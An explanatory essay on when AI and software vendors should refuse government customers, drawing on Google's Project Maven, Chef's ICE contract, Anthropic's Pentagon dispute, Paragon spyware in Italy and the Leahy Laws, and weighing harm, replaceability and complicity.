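# When an AI or software vendor should refuse a government customer

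## Why selling to governments raises a special question

Governments buy much of their software, and a growing share of their artificial intelligence, from private companies. A *government customer* may be a ministry, an agency, a police force or a military unit, and it may buy directly or through a contractor. Much of what these customers buy is what any office buys, such as email, storage and tools that keep servers running. But a government may also use a vendor's product to choose targets for an air strike or to find people it wants to deport, and the vendor then has to decide whether to sell and on what terms. The vendor's *threshold* is the point at which it should refuse, limit or end service.

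Vendors already have a standard way to restrict customers, the *usage policy* or acceptable use policy, which is a published list of forbidden uses. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compares the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. A developer makes the rules binding by writing them into its terms of service or licence, and it can then limit a user's queries or ban the account. Bans on fraud, harassment and malware are common. Five of the developers (Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Allen Institute for AI) also forbade surveillance to some extent. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 and found that all ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

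A published policy is also only a default. Klyman points out that a customer such as a weapons manufacturer may be able to negotiate a contract that permits what the public policy forbids, while regulators and the public still believe that the policy applies to everyone. For a large customer, the contract therefore matters more than the published policy. A *use restriction* is a contract term that forbids a particular use by a customer whom the vendor otherwise serves. A *red line* is a use restriction that the vendor says it will not give up at any price or under any circumstances. An *"any lawful use" clause* lets the government use the product for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that by the spring of 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted language of this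 kind for classified military work.

### How a government differs from other customers

The safeguards against software misuse are all weaker when the customer is a government than when it is, say, a bank. If a bank breaks its vendor's usage policy, the vendor has a fair chance of noticing and can close the account. If the bank has also broken the law, a regulator or court may act.

Usage policies generally include a catch-all ban on illegal uses, but the ban constrains a government less than it constrains a bank, because a government writes the law, can amend it, and employs the lawyers who first decide what it allows. The law can also permit uses that a vendor would find unacceptable. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities may buy commercially available data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans, even though the Fourth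 Amendment and several statutes seem to prohibit such surveillance. The agency that signs a contract is seldom the body that passes the statutes, and courts do rule against agencies, but a vendor that promises only to follow the law still lets its customer decide part of what its usage policy prohibits.

The government also writes many of the rules for the purchase itself. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about the US Defense Department. They considered the department an attractive customer, despite its contract rules that are foreign to the commercial market.

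A state may also lawfully use force to detain people, deport them and, in war, kill them. When a private customer does serious harm with software, usually either the customer has broken the rules or the product has failed. But a targeting system can do serious harm even when everyone follows the rules and the product works perfectly, so a policy designed to catch misuse does little to help a vendor worried about the intended use. Such a system can also save the lives of soldiers and the people they protect, so refusing to supply it has consequences too.

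Governments can also keep their uses secret. Much military and intelligence work runs on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside world. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against classified work for the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that one of their arguments was that Google cannot monitor what happens on such a network, so "trust us" becomes the only guardrail. A supplier may know little about how its product has been used. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, from the same year, reports a US official's claim that an executive at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the software firm Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied having discussed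 any specific operation, and outsiders cannot check which account is right.

These are all reasons for caution, but an elected government also has a claim to a vendor's deference that a bank does not. Voters choose it, a legislature funds it and courts review what it does, while a software executive who decides which agencies get working tools answers to shareholders. Officials take this argument seriously, and some vendors have accepted it. TechRadar reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the Pentagon's position was that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about military uses of its technology. A vendor that refuses a government customer needs to answer this argument, and two disputes from before the current generation of AI show how hard it is to do that well under pressure.

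### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven, which began in 2017, was the Pentagon's first major attempt to work with technology firms on deploying AI. The military had 1,100 drones and far more video than its analysts could watch, and it wanted machine learning to help them interpret the images so that it could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won an 18-month contract for part of the work that September, and Google itself tried to conceal its role behind ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, according to The Intercept (2018). Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March 2018. Google's executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but internally they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

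In April some 3,000 employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Global News reprinted in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The second demand went beyond this one contract and would have set a very broad threshold for refusing work.

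Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct applications, and that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once Google delivered it. That is a good reply, and it applies to almost any general-purpose product.

The other defence was that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. This is an argument from *replaceability*, the degree to which another supplier would provide the same thing if this vendor refused. The signers answered this defence less well. They said that other firms' involvement did not make the contract any less risky for Google, with its "unique history" and billions of users, and they warned of damage to the brand and to recruitment. All of that may be true, but it is advice about reputation. If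 a competitor would have built the same system, the drones would have been just as capable without Google, and the signers needed to explain why Google should still have stayed out. The letter comes closest to giving a reason in a single sentence, which says that a company cannot "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. This is a serious idea, but the signers did not develop it.

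The protesters still won. More than 4,000 people signed their letter, nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019 but would not renew it.

It was much less clear which future contracts Google would refuse. Greene also said that the company would not pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts, according to a staff email described in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), but it was unclear what counted as similar. Google was then in the running for two larger deals, a cloud contract called JEDI worth up to $10 billion and an $8 billion contract for email and document tools. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, was happy to sell the military something like Gmail but had reservations about autonomous weapons. Other employees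 opposed any further work for the Pentagon. Peter Asaro, who had organized an academics' letter, observed that many cloud services already included AI, which made it tricky to sell cloud services while refusing to sell AI.

In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained in March 2019, Google's senior vice president Kent Walker repeated the company's promise not to renew its Project Maven contract but appeared to hedge on ending its involvement in the project altogether. Google published principles in 2018 that renounced AI for weapons (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*), but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

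### Chef and US immigration enforcement, 2019

Chef Software was a much smaller company, based in Seattle, whose software automatically configured and managed servers for customers such as Facebook and IBM. It had a one-year, $95,500 contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract*. Chef also worked for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border. Both agencies had become notorious for their part in separating migrant children from their parents.

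In September 2019 an activist on Twitter drew attention to the ICE contract. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, discovered that the agency was using code he had written, and on 19 September he deleted it. The deletion broke Chef's products for some customers, and repairs took until the next morning. Vargo told Motherboard that he could not be "complicit" in what he considered acts of evil. *Complicity* here means responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

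The chief executive, Barry Crist, emailed all staff the same day. He published the email in *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors* (Crist, 2019). In it, he called family separation wrong and announced a "principled decision" to keep working with the institutions of government, whether or not Chef agreed with their policies. He did not think it was appropriate, practical or part of Chef's mission to go through government projects and choose among agencies, and he said the company should outlast many administrations.

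A day later, his chief technology officer, Corey Scobie, added in Chef's *A Personal Message From the CTO* (2019) that business executives do not get to rewrite government policy, and that withholding better software from an IT department does not change an agency's orders. He wrote that better information might even help people inside ICE reduce the number of separated families.

On 23 September Crist reversed himself and said Chef would complete its contracts with ICE and CBP but not renew them when they expired over the following year. Chef would also give an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from the two contracts to charities helping the affected families, and write an ethics policy for evaluating problematic customers. Crist said that he had hoped "traditional political checks and balances" would provide a remedy, but that they had not.

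The first email took a side just as the second did, and its position, "serve every lawful agency", needed a defence. Crist and Scobie gave several arguments for it, each of which could be wrong. Whether a company can assess its customers' projects depends on the company and the project. There was also little evidence that better software would help separated families. The technology news site GeekWire noted reports that CBP struggled to reunite families partly because its software could not record how separated relatives were connected. Bad software made a bad policy worse in that case, but this hardly shows that a tool for configuring servers would have helped.

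Crist's case for serving every agency depended most on *democratic correction*, the discovery and repair of government misuse by elections, legislatures, courts, auditors and the press. This premise became apparent only when he stopped believing that correction was coming, and his case collapsed within days.

The refusal also needed a defence, and it got little. Neither email contains any new fact about ICE or CBP. Crist already thought the policies wrong on the 19th, when he was willing to serve the agencies, and employees had been urging him to change course for a year. If the policies violated "basic human rights", as he now wrote, why go on supplying the agencies for up to another year? And why stop at these two, when Chef remained proud of its work for the rest of the government? There may be good answers, since keeping one's contracts has moral weight and these two agencies were the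 ones carrying out the policy. Crist later gave Bloomberg a more practical account, saying that he had feared for employees' safety, that opinion about ICE inside the company was mixed, and that the decision had greatly reduced friction. Palantir, under similar pressure, extended its own immigration contract through 2022.

Asked whether ICE might retaliate, Crist said he found it hard to imagine there would be no blowback. He was risking very little compared with what happened to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted terms covering all lawful purposes, cancelled its contracts with the company and designated it a national security supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation. A divided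 appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What a threshold must specify

Google and Chef both worked out their limits after the protests had started. A vendor that wants to do better has to settle in advance what its threshold for refusal applies to, what standard it uses, what evidence triggers it, and who decides.

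A threshold for refusal can apply to a whole country, an agency, a project or a single use. Chef dropped two agencies as customers, while Google dropped a project and then found it could not define what counted as another project of the same kind.

A vendor's standard determines how bad things must be before it refuses a government customer. The Google letter's phrase "the business of war" would seem to rule out software for a field hospital as well as software for a missile. Crist's appeal to basic human rights draws finer distinctions, but he also considered whether a bad policy was likely to be corrected. He was prepared to serve agencies whose policies he thought wrong as long as he expected somebody else to correct them.

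Chef could easily find evidence because family separation was public knowledge. Evidence of misuse is much harder to get on a classified network. A vendor that insists on proof there may never get it, but if it relies on press reports, it may act on a false one.

At Chef, Crist made the decision about the government customer with his executives' support, but Vargo had already made his own decision, which took customers' systems down. The Google employees who celebrated the end of Maven reminded one another not to be "cut out of the process" when the company wrote its principles. The Pentagon would leave the vendor out of decisions about use. The official who spoke to Axios called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier, so the vendor's last decision would be whether to sign.

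## Refusing a country, an agency, a project or a use

What a vendor has to find out depends on how broadly it sets its limit. It can refuse a whole country knowing little more than who is paying. If it forbids a single use, such as searching for a face in a crowd, it has to know what officials do with the product after they buy it, which they may not want to disclose.

### Countries

Helsing, a Munich company that has built military AI since 2021, sells to democracies and has to decide which countries qualify. Its *Dedication To Mission* mentions "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for judging potential customers but does not spell them out. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, the company began with the Economist's Democracy Index, which scores countries. The index was little help with countries in the "gray zone" or with the moral standards a country follows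 in war, and the founders now make the final decision themselves. Their judgment is probably better than the index's scores, but outsiders cannot check it as they could a published score.

A rule against selling to certain countries is easy to apply. Sales staff can use it before the first meeting, and a customer can do little to argue around it. The rule is also justified in principle, because a vendor can hope that courts, voters or reporters will catch misuse in a democracy, but not in a dictatorship, where the pensions office may hand its new software to the secret police and no judge will object. This is a good reason to refuse a dictatorship even some products that look harmless.

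That caution often harms the people living under the government. A strict country rule denies scheduling software to a public hospital because of what the security service does. The same rule allows anything an elected government chooses to do with the software. Better country ratings might help a little. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lowers a country's score if its government deploys AI systems that the index classes as an unacceptable risk. But a score for a whole country still does not show which ministry wants the software, or for what.

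Anthropic restricts access based on a customer's ownership as well as its location. Its terms already barred use in China and some other places, but Chinese companies kept getting access, for instance through their subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled through ownership from a barred region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. The ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

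Anthropic justifies its ban on sales to Chinese companies by citing the government's power over them. It argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees prefer. If so, a vendor that sells to the company risks selling to the state. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the aim was to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology.

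The argument applies even to customers that have done nothing wrong, which is both a strength and a drawback. If a Chinese company owns 51 percent of a shipping firm in Rotterdam, the firm loses access to Claude even if its business is blameless. If the Chinese company owns 49 percent, the firm may keep access, unless Anthropic finds that the company controls it in some other way. Tracing shares through holding companies takes work, though far less than finding out what a customer does with a model. Individuals can also get around the restrictions. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that some users in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise their location.

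Anthropic bases its regional bans on "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and it also worries that Chinese firms will use its models to train competing ones. Those are respectable reasons for a company to have, but a vendor that wants to judge governments by how they treat people will need a different rule.

### A democracies-only rule in practice: Paragon

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company founded in 2019, sells spyware called Graphite. It reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps without taking over the whole device (Deibert, *Paragon’s Spyware*, 2025). Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware. Paragon said it sold only to democracies, and it also claimed to have safeguards against the abuses that made its rival NSO Group notorious (Citizen Lab, *Virtue or Vice?*, 2025).

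Italy should have been an easy customer to approve, because it has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. Early in 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted dozens of people. The Guardian's *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (2025) reported 90 alleged targets in two dozen countries, including an Italian investigative journalist and two activists who had criticised the Italian government. The journalist, Francesco Cancellato, edits the news site Fanpage. CyberScoop reported that another activist, David Yambio, said spyware had targeted him while he was giving the International Criminal Court confidential information about torture victims.

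Paragon suspended and then ended its Italian contract within a week of WhatsApp's announcement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy*. The prime minister's office denied that the government or its domestic intelligence services were behind the attacks on the journalist and the activists. In June the Italian parliament's intelligence committee, COPASIR, acknowledged that the country's services had used Graphite on activists' phones, according to *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. The committee found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato.

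The two sides disagree about how the contract ended. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*, Paragon says it offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato in breach of Italian law and the contract. Paragon says it ended the contract when they declined. Italian officials denied that Paragon had ended the contract unilaterally. They also said giving the company access for such a check would damage the reputation of Italy's services among their foreign counterparts, according to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025). COPASIR said it had queried the Paragon databases itself and considered this as good as the check Paragon had offered.

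WhatsApp and a university laboratory in Canada exposed the attacks before Italy's parliament investigated them. A defender of the democracy rule could still say, with some justification, that the system worked, because the press reported the scandal, a parliamentary committee investigated, and the contract ended, none of which would have happened in a dictatorship. But the committee's findings did not condemn the surveillance of the activists. Associated Press' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds* reports that a member of the cabinet insisted Italy had "rigorously respected" the law. If it did, Paragon's rule allowed a government to spy lawfully on people who criticised it, and a vendor needs to decide whether that is acceptable.

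Paragon offered to check for a breach of contract, so its contract evidently restricted uses as well, and the country rule was not its only protection. But Paragon needed the customer's help to establish whether the customer had broken the restriction. By its own account, it stopped serving the country because it could not settle that question for one phone.

The United States is a harder test for a democracy rule. In September 2024 ICE, one of the two agencies that Chef had dropped, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The Biden administration paused the contract for review, and ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, after the Italian affair. A democracy rule would approve this sale, as it would approve a sale to any other US agency. Some people think an immigration agency should have phone spyware and others are appalled by the idea, and a rule that considers only whether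 the country is a democracy can't settle that disagreement.

It is also unclear how strictly Paragon applied its rule. Schneier's *Report on Paragon Spyware* quotes Citizen Lab, which mapped servers it attributes to Graphite and identified suspected deployments in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so if the attribution is right, Paragon used a broad definition of democracy.

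### Agencies and the Leahy Laws

A vendor can judge individual agencies instead of whole countries, as Chef did and as Palantir has done when it distinguished between two US border agencies. The US government has the most developed rule of this kind. The Leahy Laws, sponsored by Senator Patrick Leahy in the 1990s, prohibit American assistance to any unit of a foreign security force if credible information links that unit to a gross violation of human rights. In practice, officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape under colour of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025). A unit may be as small as a single police station, and the rest of the country's forces can still receive aid.

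"Credible information" is a deliberately low standard, meaning information that an official can rely on in making a decision. Congress has more recently referred to a "reasonable belief" that a violation occurred. *Additional Guidance, Monitoring, and Training Could Improve Implementation of the Leahy Laws* (2013), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that the State Department's guidance treated major international human rights groups and most independent newspapers as relatively credible. Vendors could reasonably borrow this standard, since they will almost never have proof that would satisfy a court.

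Vetting starts when an embassy proposes a unit or a person for assistance. Embassy staff run consular, political, security and human rights checks. In most cases, analysts in Washington then search their own files and databases. If the candidate is an individual, they also vet the individual's unit. The department then approves, suspends or rejects the case. After a rejection, aid can resume only if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. Under the department's guidance, transferring an offender or merely opening an investigation was not enough. At the time of the 2013 audit, candidates from functional democracies with no significant human rights concerns needed vetting only at the embassy. The department thus used the candidate's country to decide how much vetting was needed, which seems a better use of a country rating than deciding whether to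 approve the aid.

Congress set aside $20 million for this vetting in the 2024 fiscal year, and the department can draw on embassies and intelligence files that no software company has. A vendor can reuse only the results that the department publishes, and these are limited. By May 2025 the department had named only 113 barred units, and its latest list covered 2022, according to Keith and Uppal's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws*, a report for the advocacy group Human Rights First. Former officials told Keith and Uppal that the department considers thousands of units ineligible. Part of the gap may arise because when officials cannot agree about a unit, the department suspends it instead of formally rejecting it, and suspended units do not appear on the list.

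Vetting seldom ends in a rejection. According to NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*, the department completed 227,571 cases in fiscal 2024, rejected 96 of them on human rights grounds (about one in 2,400), and suspended another 1,383 for further human rights review. We can't tell from the number of rejections whether the process is a formality or works by discouraging nominations, since embassies presumably avoid proposing units that they know will fail.

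A rule that refuses particular agencies depends on names and organisation charts, which the government it is meant to restrain can change. In 2017 a police unit in El Salvador carried out documented extrajudicial killings, yet American aid reportedly continued until the unit disbanded the next year. Several of its officers moved to a new unit, which later received American support too.

Another weakness appears when aid goes to a government in bulk and nobody knows in advance which units will get it. The United States then gives the government a list of barred units and gets its written promise not to supply them. The State Department's inspector general counted 22 such agreements in force in September 2024 (State OIG, 2024). A software vendor faces the same problem when a ministry buys a central licence and hands out the accounts itself. The vendor can ask for the same promise, but will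 have as much trouble checking whether the ministry keeps it.

The department also applies the rule less strictly to important partners. According to GAO's *State Can Improve Response to Allegations of Civilians Harmed by U.S. Arms* (2025), it had barred 11 units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan and three in Egypt by February 2025. Keith and Uppal conclude that it had never barred an Israeli one. The facts of each case might explain that difference, but differences in the review procedure are harder to explain that way. Eleven senators, in a letter from Senator Van Hollen's office (2025), cite press accounts of an inspector general's report which found that reviews of Israeli units involve higher-level officials and take longer than reviews for other countries. The same report described a backlog of "many hundreds" of potential violations that would take years to clear. Vendors are likely to face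 similar pressure, since the customer whose record most needs an honest review may also bring in the most revenue.

The US government does not apply the Leahy Laws to weapons that a country buys with its own money, and nearly all software sales are paid for this way. A vendor that wants an agency rule can borrow the Leahy test, but it would have to apply the test itself.

### Projects and uses

Under a project rule, the vendor keeps its general licence with an agency but declines to build a particular tool. Google's head of AI took a similar position in 2018, when he was content to sell email to the military but not to help with autonomous weapons. Someone at the vendor has to read each statement of work, the document in which a customer describes what it wants built, and ask what the tool is for. This takes more work than checking a country against a list, but because the vendor's own engineers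 would build the tool, the vendor usually learns a good deal about the project before it has to decide.

The project rule will sometimes stop useful work, because a system that identifies targets in drone video may also identify civilians near them. It also doesn't cover standard products. ICE used Chef's standard server-management software, so under a project rule Chef's critics would have had no project to object to.

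A use restriction, such as either of Anthropic's two red lines for the Pentagon, is more precise than refusing a country, an agency or a project. A well-drafted one excludes very little legitimate use, so an agency's payroll office, for example, can keep its software. The drawback is that somebody has to find out after delivery whether the customer complies.

The US government's record of tracking how foreign forces use American weapons is discouraging. Its monitoring programmes check whether a foreign army stores its American equipment safely, but GAO found that they do not check how the army uses it. Officials did not investigate reports that Honduran military police had shot civilians with American rifles. In 2023 the State Department began a process for reviewing reports of civilian harm. It expected to finish each case within two months, and later estimated that each would take about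 100 hours of work. By April 2025 it had 634 reports and had not finished reviewing any of them within two months. The department has since told GAO that it would not have the resources to run the process effectively.

Software, unlike a rifle, can record what its users do, but logs help a vendor enforce a use restriction only if the vendor, or somebody it trusts, can read them. Paragon's system had logs, but Italian intelligence declined the company's proposal to check them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*.

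### One ministry, four requests

Suppose the interior ministry of an elected government approaches a vendor with four requests. Its personnel office wants payroll software. The border guard wants forecasts of queues at crossings. The riot police want to search for faces in crowds, and a new analysis office wants a list of protest organisers. Newspapers and human rights groups have credibly reported that the riot police tortured detainees last year. The table shows what happens under four rules a vendor might adopt.

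| Request | Sell only to democracies | Refuse units with credible reports of gross abuse | Refuse to build surveillance tools | Forbid face search in crowds and tracking of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Border queue forecasts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Face search in crowds | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| List of protest organisers | Allowed | Allowed, as the office has no record | Blocked only if the ministry orders a custom tool | Blocked on paper |

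Under the country rule, the vendor's decision doesn't depend on what the ministry asks for. The vendor approves every request, but if the same ministry belonged to a dictatorship, it would refuse them all, including the payroll.

The agency rule stops the face search only because the riot police requested it. If the border guard had asked instead, the vendor would have agreed, and the border guard could then have run searches for its colleagues. The analysis office gets its list because it is too new to have a record of abuse. The vendor could close both gaps by treating the whole ministry as one agency. But the border guard would then lose its queue forecasts and travellers would wait longer, even though the forecasts need only counts of people and don't threaten protesters.

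The project rule loses its advantage when the vendor sells the ministry a general-purpose model. The analysis office no longer has to order a tool for finding organisers, because an analyst can paste police reports and social media posts into the model and ask who called each march. The vendor has no statement of work to review, and the personnel office uses the same licence to draft pension letters. Current models also write software well, so the ministry's own staff may be able to use one to build much of the face search system that the vendor refused to build. In 2017 the Pentagon needed Google's engineers for Maven, so their refusal to work on it had an effect.

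A vendor that licenses its standard product to a ministry can still refuse extra help with a particular project. It decides whether to send engineers, train a special version of the model on police files, or switch off safeguards that apply to other customers. A project rule can govern that help, but not what the ministry does with the standard product. To control that, the vendor has to restrict uses or withhold the licence from the offices it distrusts.

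Restricting uses is difficult even with perfect monitoring, because the same request can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In many countries the organisers of a march must notify the police beforehand, and the officer who closes the roads needs their names and telephone numbers. That officer and the analysis office might type the same request into the model. A contract that forbids lists of protest organisers blocks the traffic officer's harmless request, but if it forbids only lists made to suppress protest, the analysis office can say that it is planning road closures.

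## How bad is too bad: harm, contribution and replaceability

Suppose the analysis office gets its list of protest organisers, and the ministry uses it to lock some of them up without charge. Three vendors have helped. One licensed the office software that officials use to type the detention orders. Another rents the ministry cloud storage for the phone calls it intercepts. The third built a custom tool that ranks people by how urgently the police should detain them. Almost everyone would judge the toolmaker more harshly than the office software company, but it is hard to explain why, and harder to say what the storage company should have done.

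A vendor could judge a sale to a government by how much harm it adds compared with refusing. It could also judge by its complicity in the customer's wrongdoing, which may remain even if refusing would have changed nothing. Or it could refuse to help with certain things, whatever the consequences. Vendors under pressure usually say the customer could easily replace them, and these standards differ most when that is true.

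### The harm a sale adds

According to the replaceability argument that Google's managers used over Maven, the harm a sale adds is the harm that happens with the sale minus the harm that would happen without it. If a rival would deliver the same tool on the same day, the added harm is zero.

In an example with invented numbers, the detention tool will run for five years, and with it the ministry will wrongly detain 20 more people a month than its officers could find by hand, or 1,200 in all. If the vendor refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will supply a tool instead. The estimate that refusing prevents a tenth of the harm, or 120 detentions, is right only if the rival delivers at once and its tool works equally well.

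| What happens if the vendor refuses | Expected detentions without the sale | Detentions the sale adds |
|---|---|---|
| A rival certainly delivers an equal tool at once | 1,200 | 0 |
| 90% chance of an equal tool at once | 1,080 | 120 |
| 90% chance of an equal tool, six months late | 972 | 228 |
| 90% chance of a weaker tool (16 people a month), six months late | 778 | 422 |
| 90% chance of a careless tool (25 people a month), six months late | 1,215 | −15 |

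If the rival is slow and mediocre, refusing prevents more than a third of the detentions, even though the ministry will probably get its tool eventually. If the mediocre rival also charges a quarter more and the ministry's budget is fixed, the ministry can afford the tool in only four-fifths of its districts. The original vendor's sale then adds about 578 detentions.

Refusing a contract can do slightly more harm than selling if the work would go to a careless rival whose tool catches many more bystanders. A vendor that wants the contract will prefer to talk about this case. Chef's technology chief made a similar argument when he suggested that better information might help ICE separate fewer families. But a vendor that argues this way needs evidence about the rival's product, and it should be suspicious of its own estimate, since it gets paid if the estimate favors selling.

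The subtraction should also include any good the sale does. Selling the office software probably does no net harm, because officials can type a detention order in any word processor, and the personnel office uses the same licence to pay people.

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that the argument would excuse nearly anything, since somebody will always take a job even as a hired killer. Most people therefore dismiss it, but it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts right or wrong by their consequences, as Glover broadly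 does.

Glover answers by counting more of the consequences. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful work, which the other applicants might not have done. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist criticise those who do such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible. That person has to lie every day, and may find it hard to be honest outside work. A vendor that accepts a contract hoping to make the work less harmful from inside should expect similar trouble.

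Glover thinks people especially underrate "spirals", in which each act changes how others behave. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it drops, so even fewer people want it. One vendor's refusal might make the next refusal easier in the same way, though Glover concedes that we often can't predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. A vendor that refuses quietly can't expect to start one, because nobody hears about the refusal.

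Another excuse is that the vendor's share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover replies with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit has now noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total, which is one whole lunch. A ministry may likewise have a hundred suppliers, each of which speeds up the detentions imperceptibly. By Glover's reasoning, each supplier is responsible for its fraction of the harm. This reasoning does not answer the replaceability argument, because a rival that stepped in would contribute the same fraction.

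Glover accepts that the scientist does no wrong by taking the job if somebody else really would do the same thing and all the side effects together still favour taking it. He imagines an obscure researcher with a large family, no influence and no other prospects, for whom this might be true. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, warns that people who believed this would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour with bad arguments that their actions change nothing.

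### Who took the work

When Google decided to leave Maven, the Pentagon had nine months to find a successor, and Palantir later became the project's main software supplier. Chef gave its two agencies up to a year. By giving so much notice, both companies reduced the delay their refusals caused, which was one of the main ways refusing could have prevented harm.

When Anthropic held to its red lines in 2026, the Pentagon could turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted "any lawful use" terms. Google had itself withdrawn from a Pentagon project in 2018.

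This is good evidence that the US military can find another supplier, but much weaker evidence that refusing makes no difference, because outsiders do not know how long the switch took in either case or how well the substitutes worked. The Pentagon's threats suggest that it did not want to lose Claude, since a customer that can switch suppliers quickly has little reason to threaten one. The threats may also have been meant to frighten other suppliers.

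Bowne's survey gives little support to Glover's hope that one refusal will encourage others. Nearly 65 percent of participants from commercial AI firms were at least somewhat comfortable with the Defense Department using AI for lethal purposes, and 11 percent disagreed. The difficulty and cost of the work seemed to affect a firm's decision to contract more than ethical worries did. Bowne suggests that the Maven protests may not have been typical of the industry. A firm that is comfortable with lethal uses in general could still refuse to support fully autonomous weapons, so the survey does not show how many firms would have sided with Anthropic. It does suggest that a vendor that refuses should not expect many others to join it.

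Engineers who refuse may be replaceable too, which could make it easier for a rival vendor to take the contract. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most of them put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues in their job search. Those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled them often explained that they wanted the money or that unethical workplaces were impossible to avoid. The sample is too small to represent all such students.

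Refusing probably prevented some harm in these cases, though less than the people who demanded refusal had hoped. A vendor that bases its whole policy on how much difference its refusal would make will sometimes have no reason to refuse.

### Complicity without making a difference

The Google employees who wrote that a company cannot outsource its moral responsibility needed an explanation of how a company can be responsible for harm it could not have prevented. The philosopher Christopher Kutz had offered one in 2000, in *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age*. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of his talk on the book, Kutz begins with two ordinary assumptions, that people are accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened. But members of a large group can often truthfully say that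 they made no difference and had no control, so these assumptions could leave nobody accountable for what the group did. One of Kutz's examples is someone who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system.

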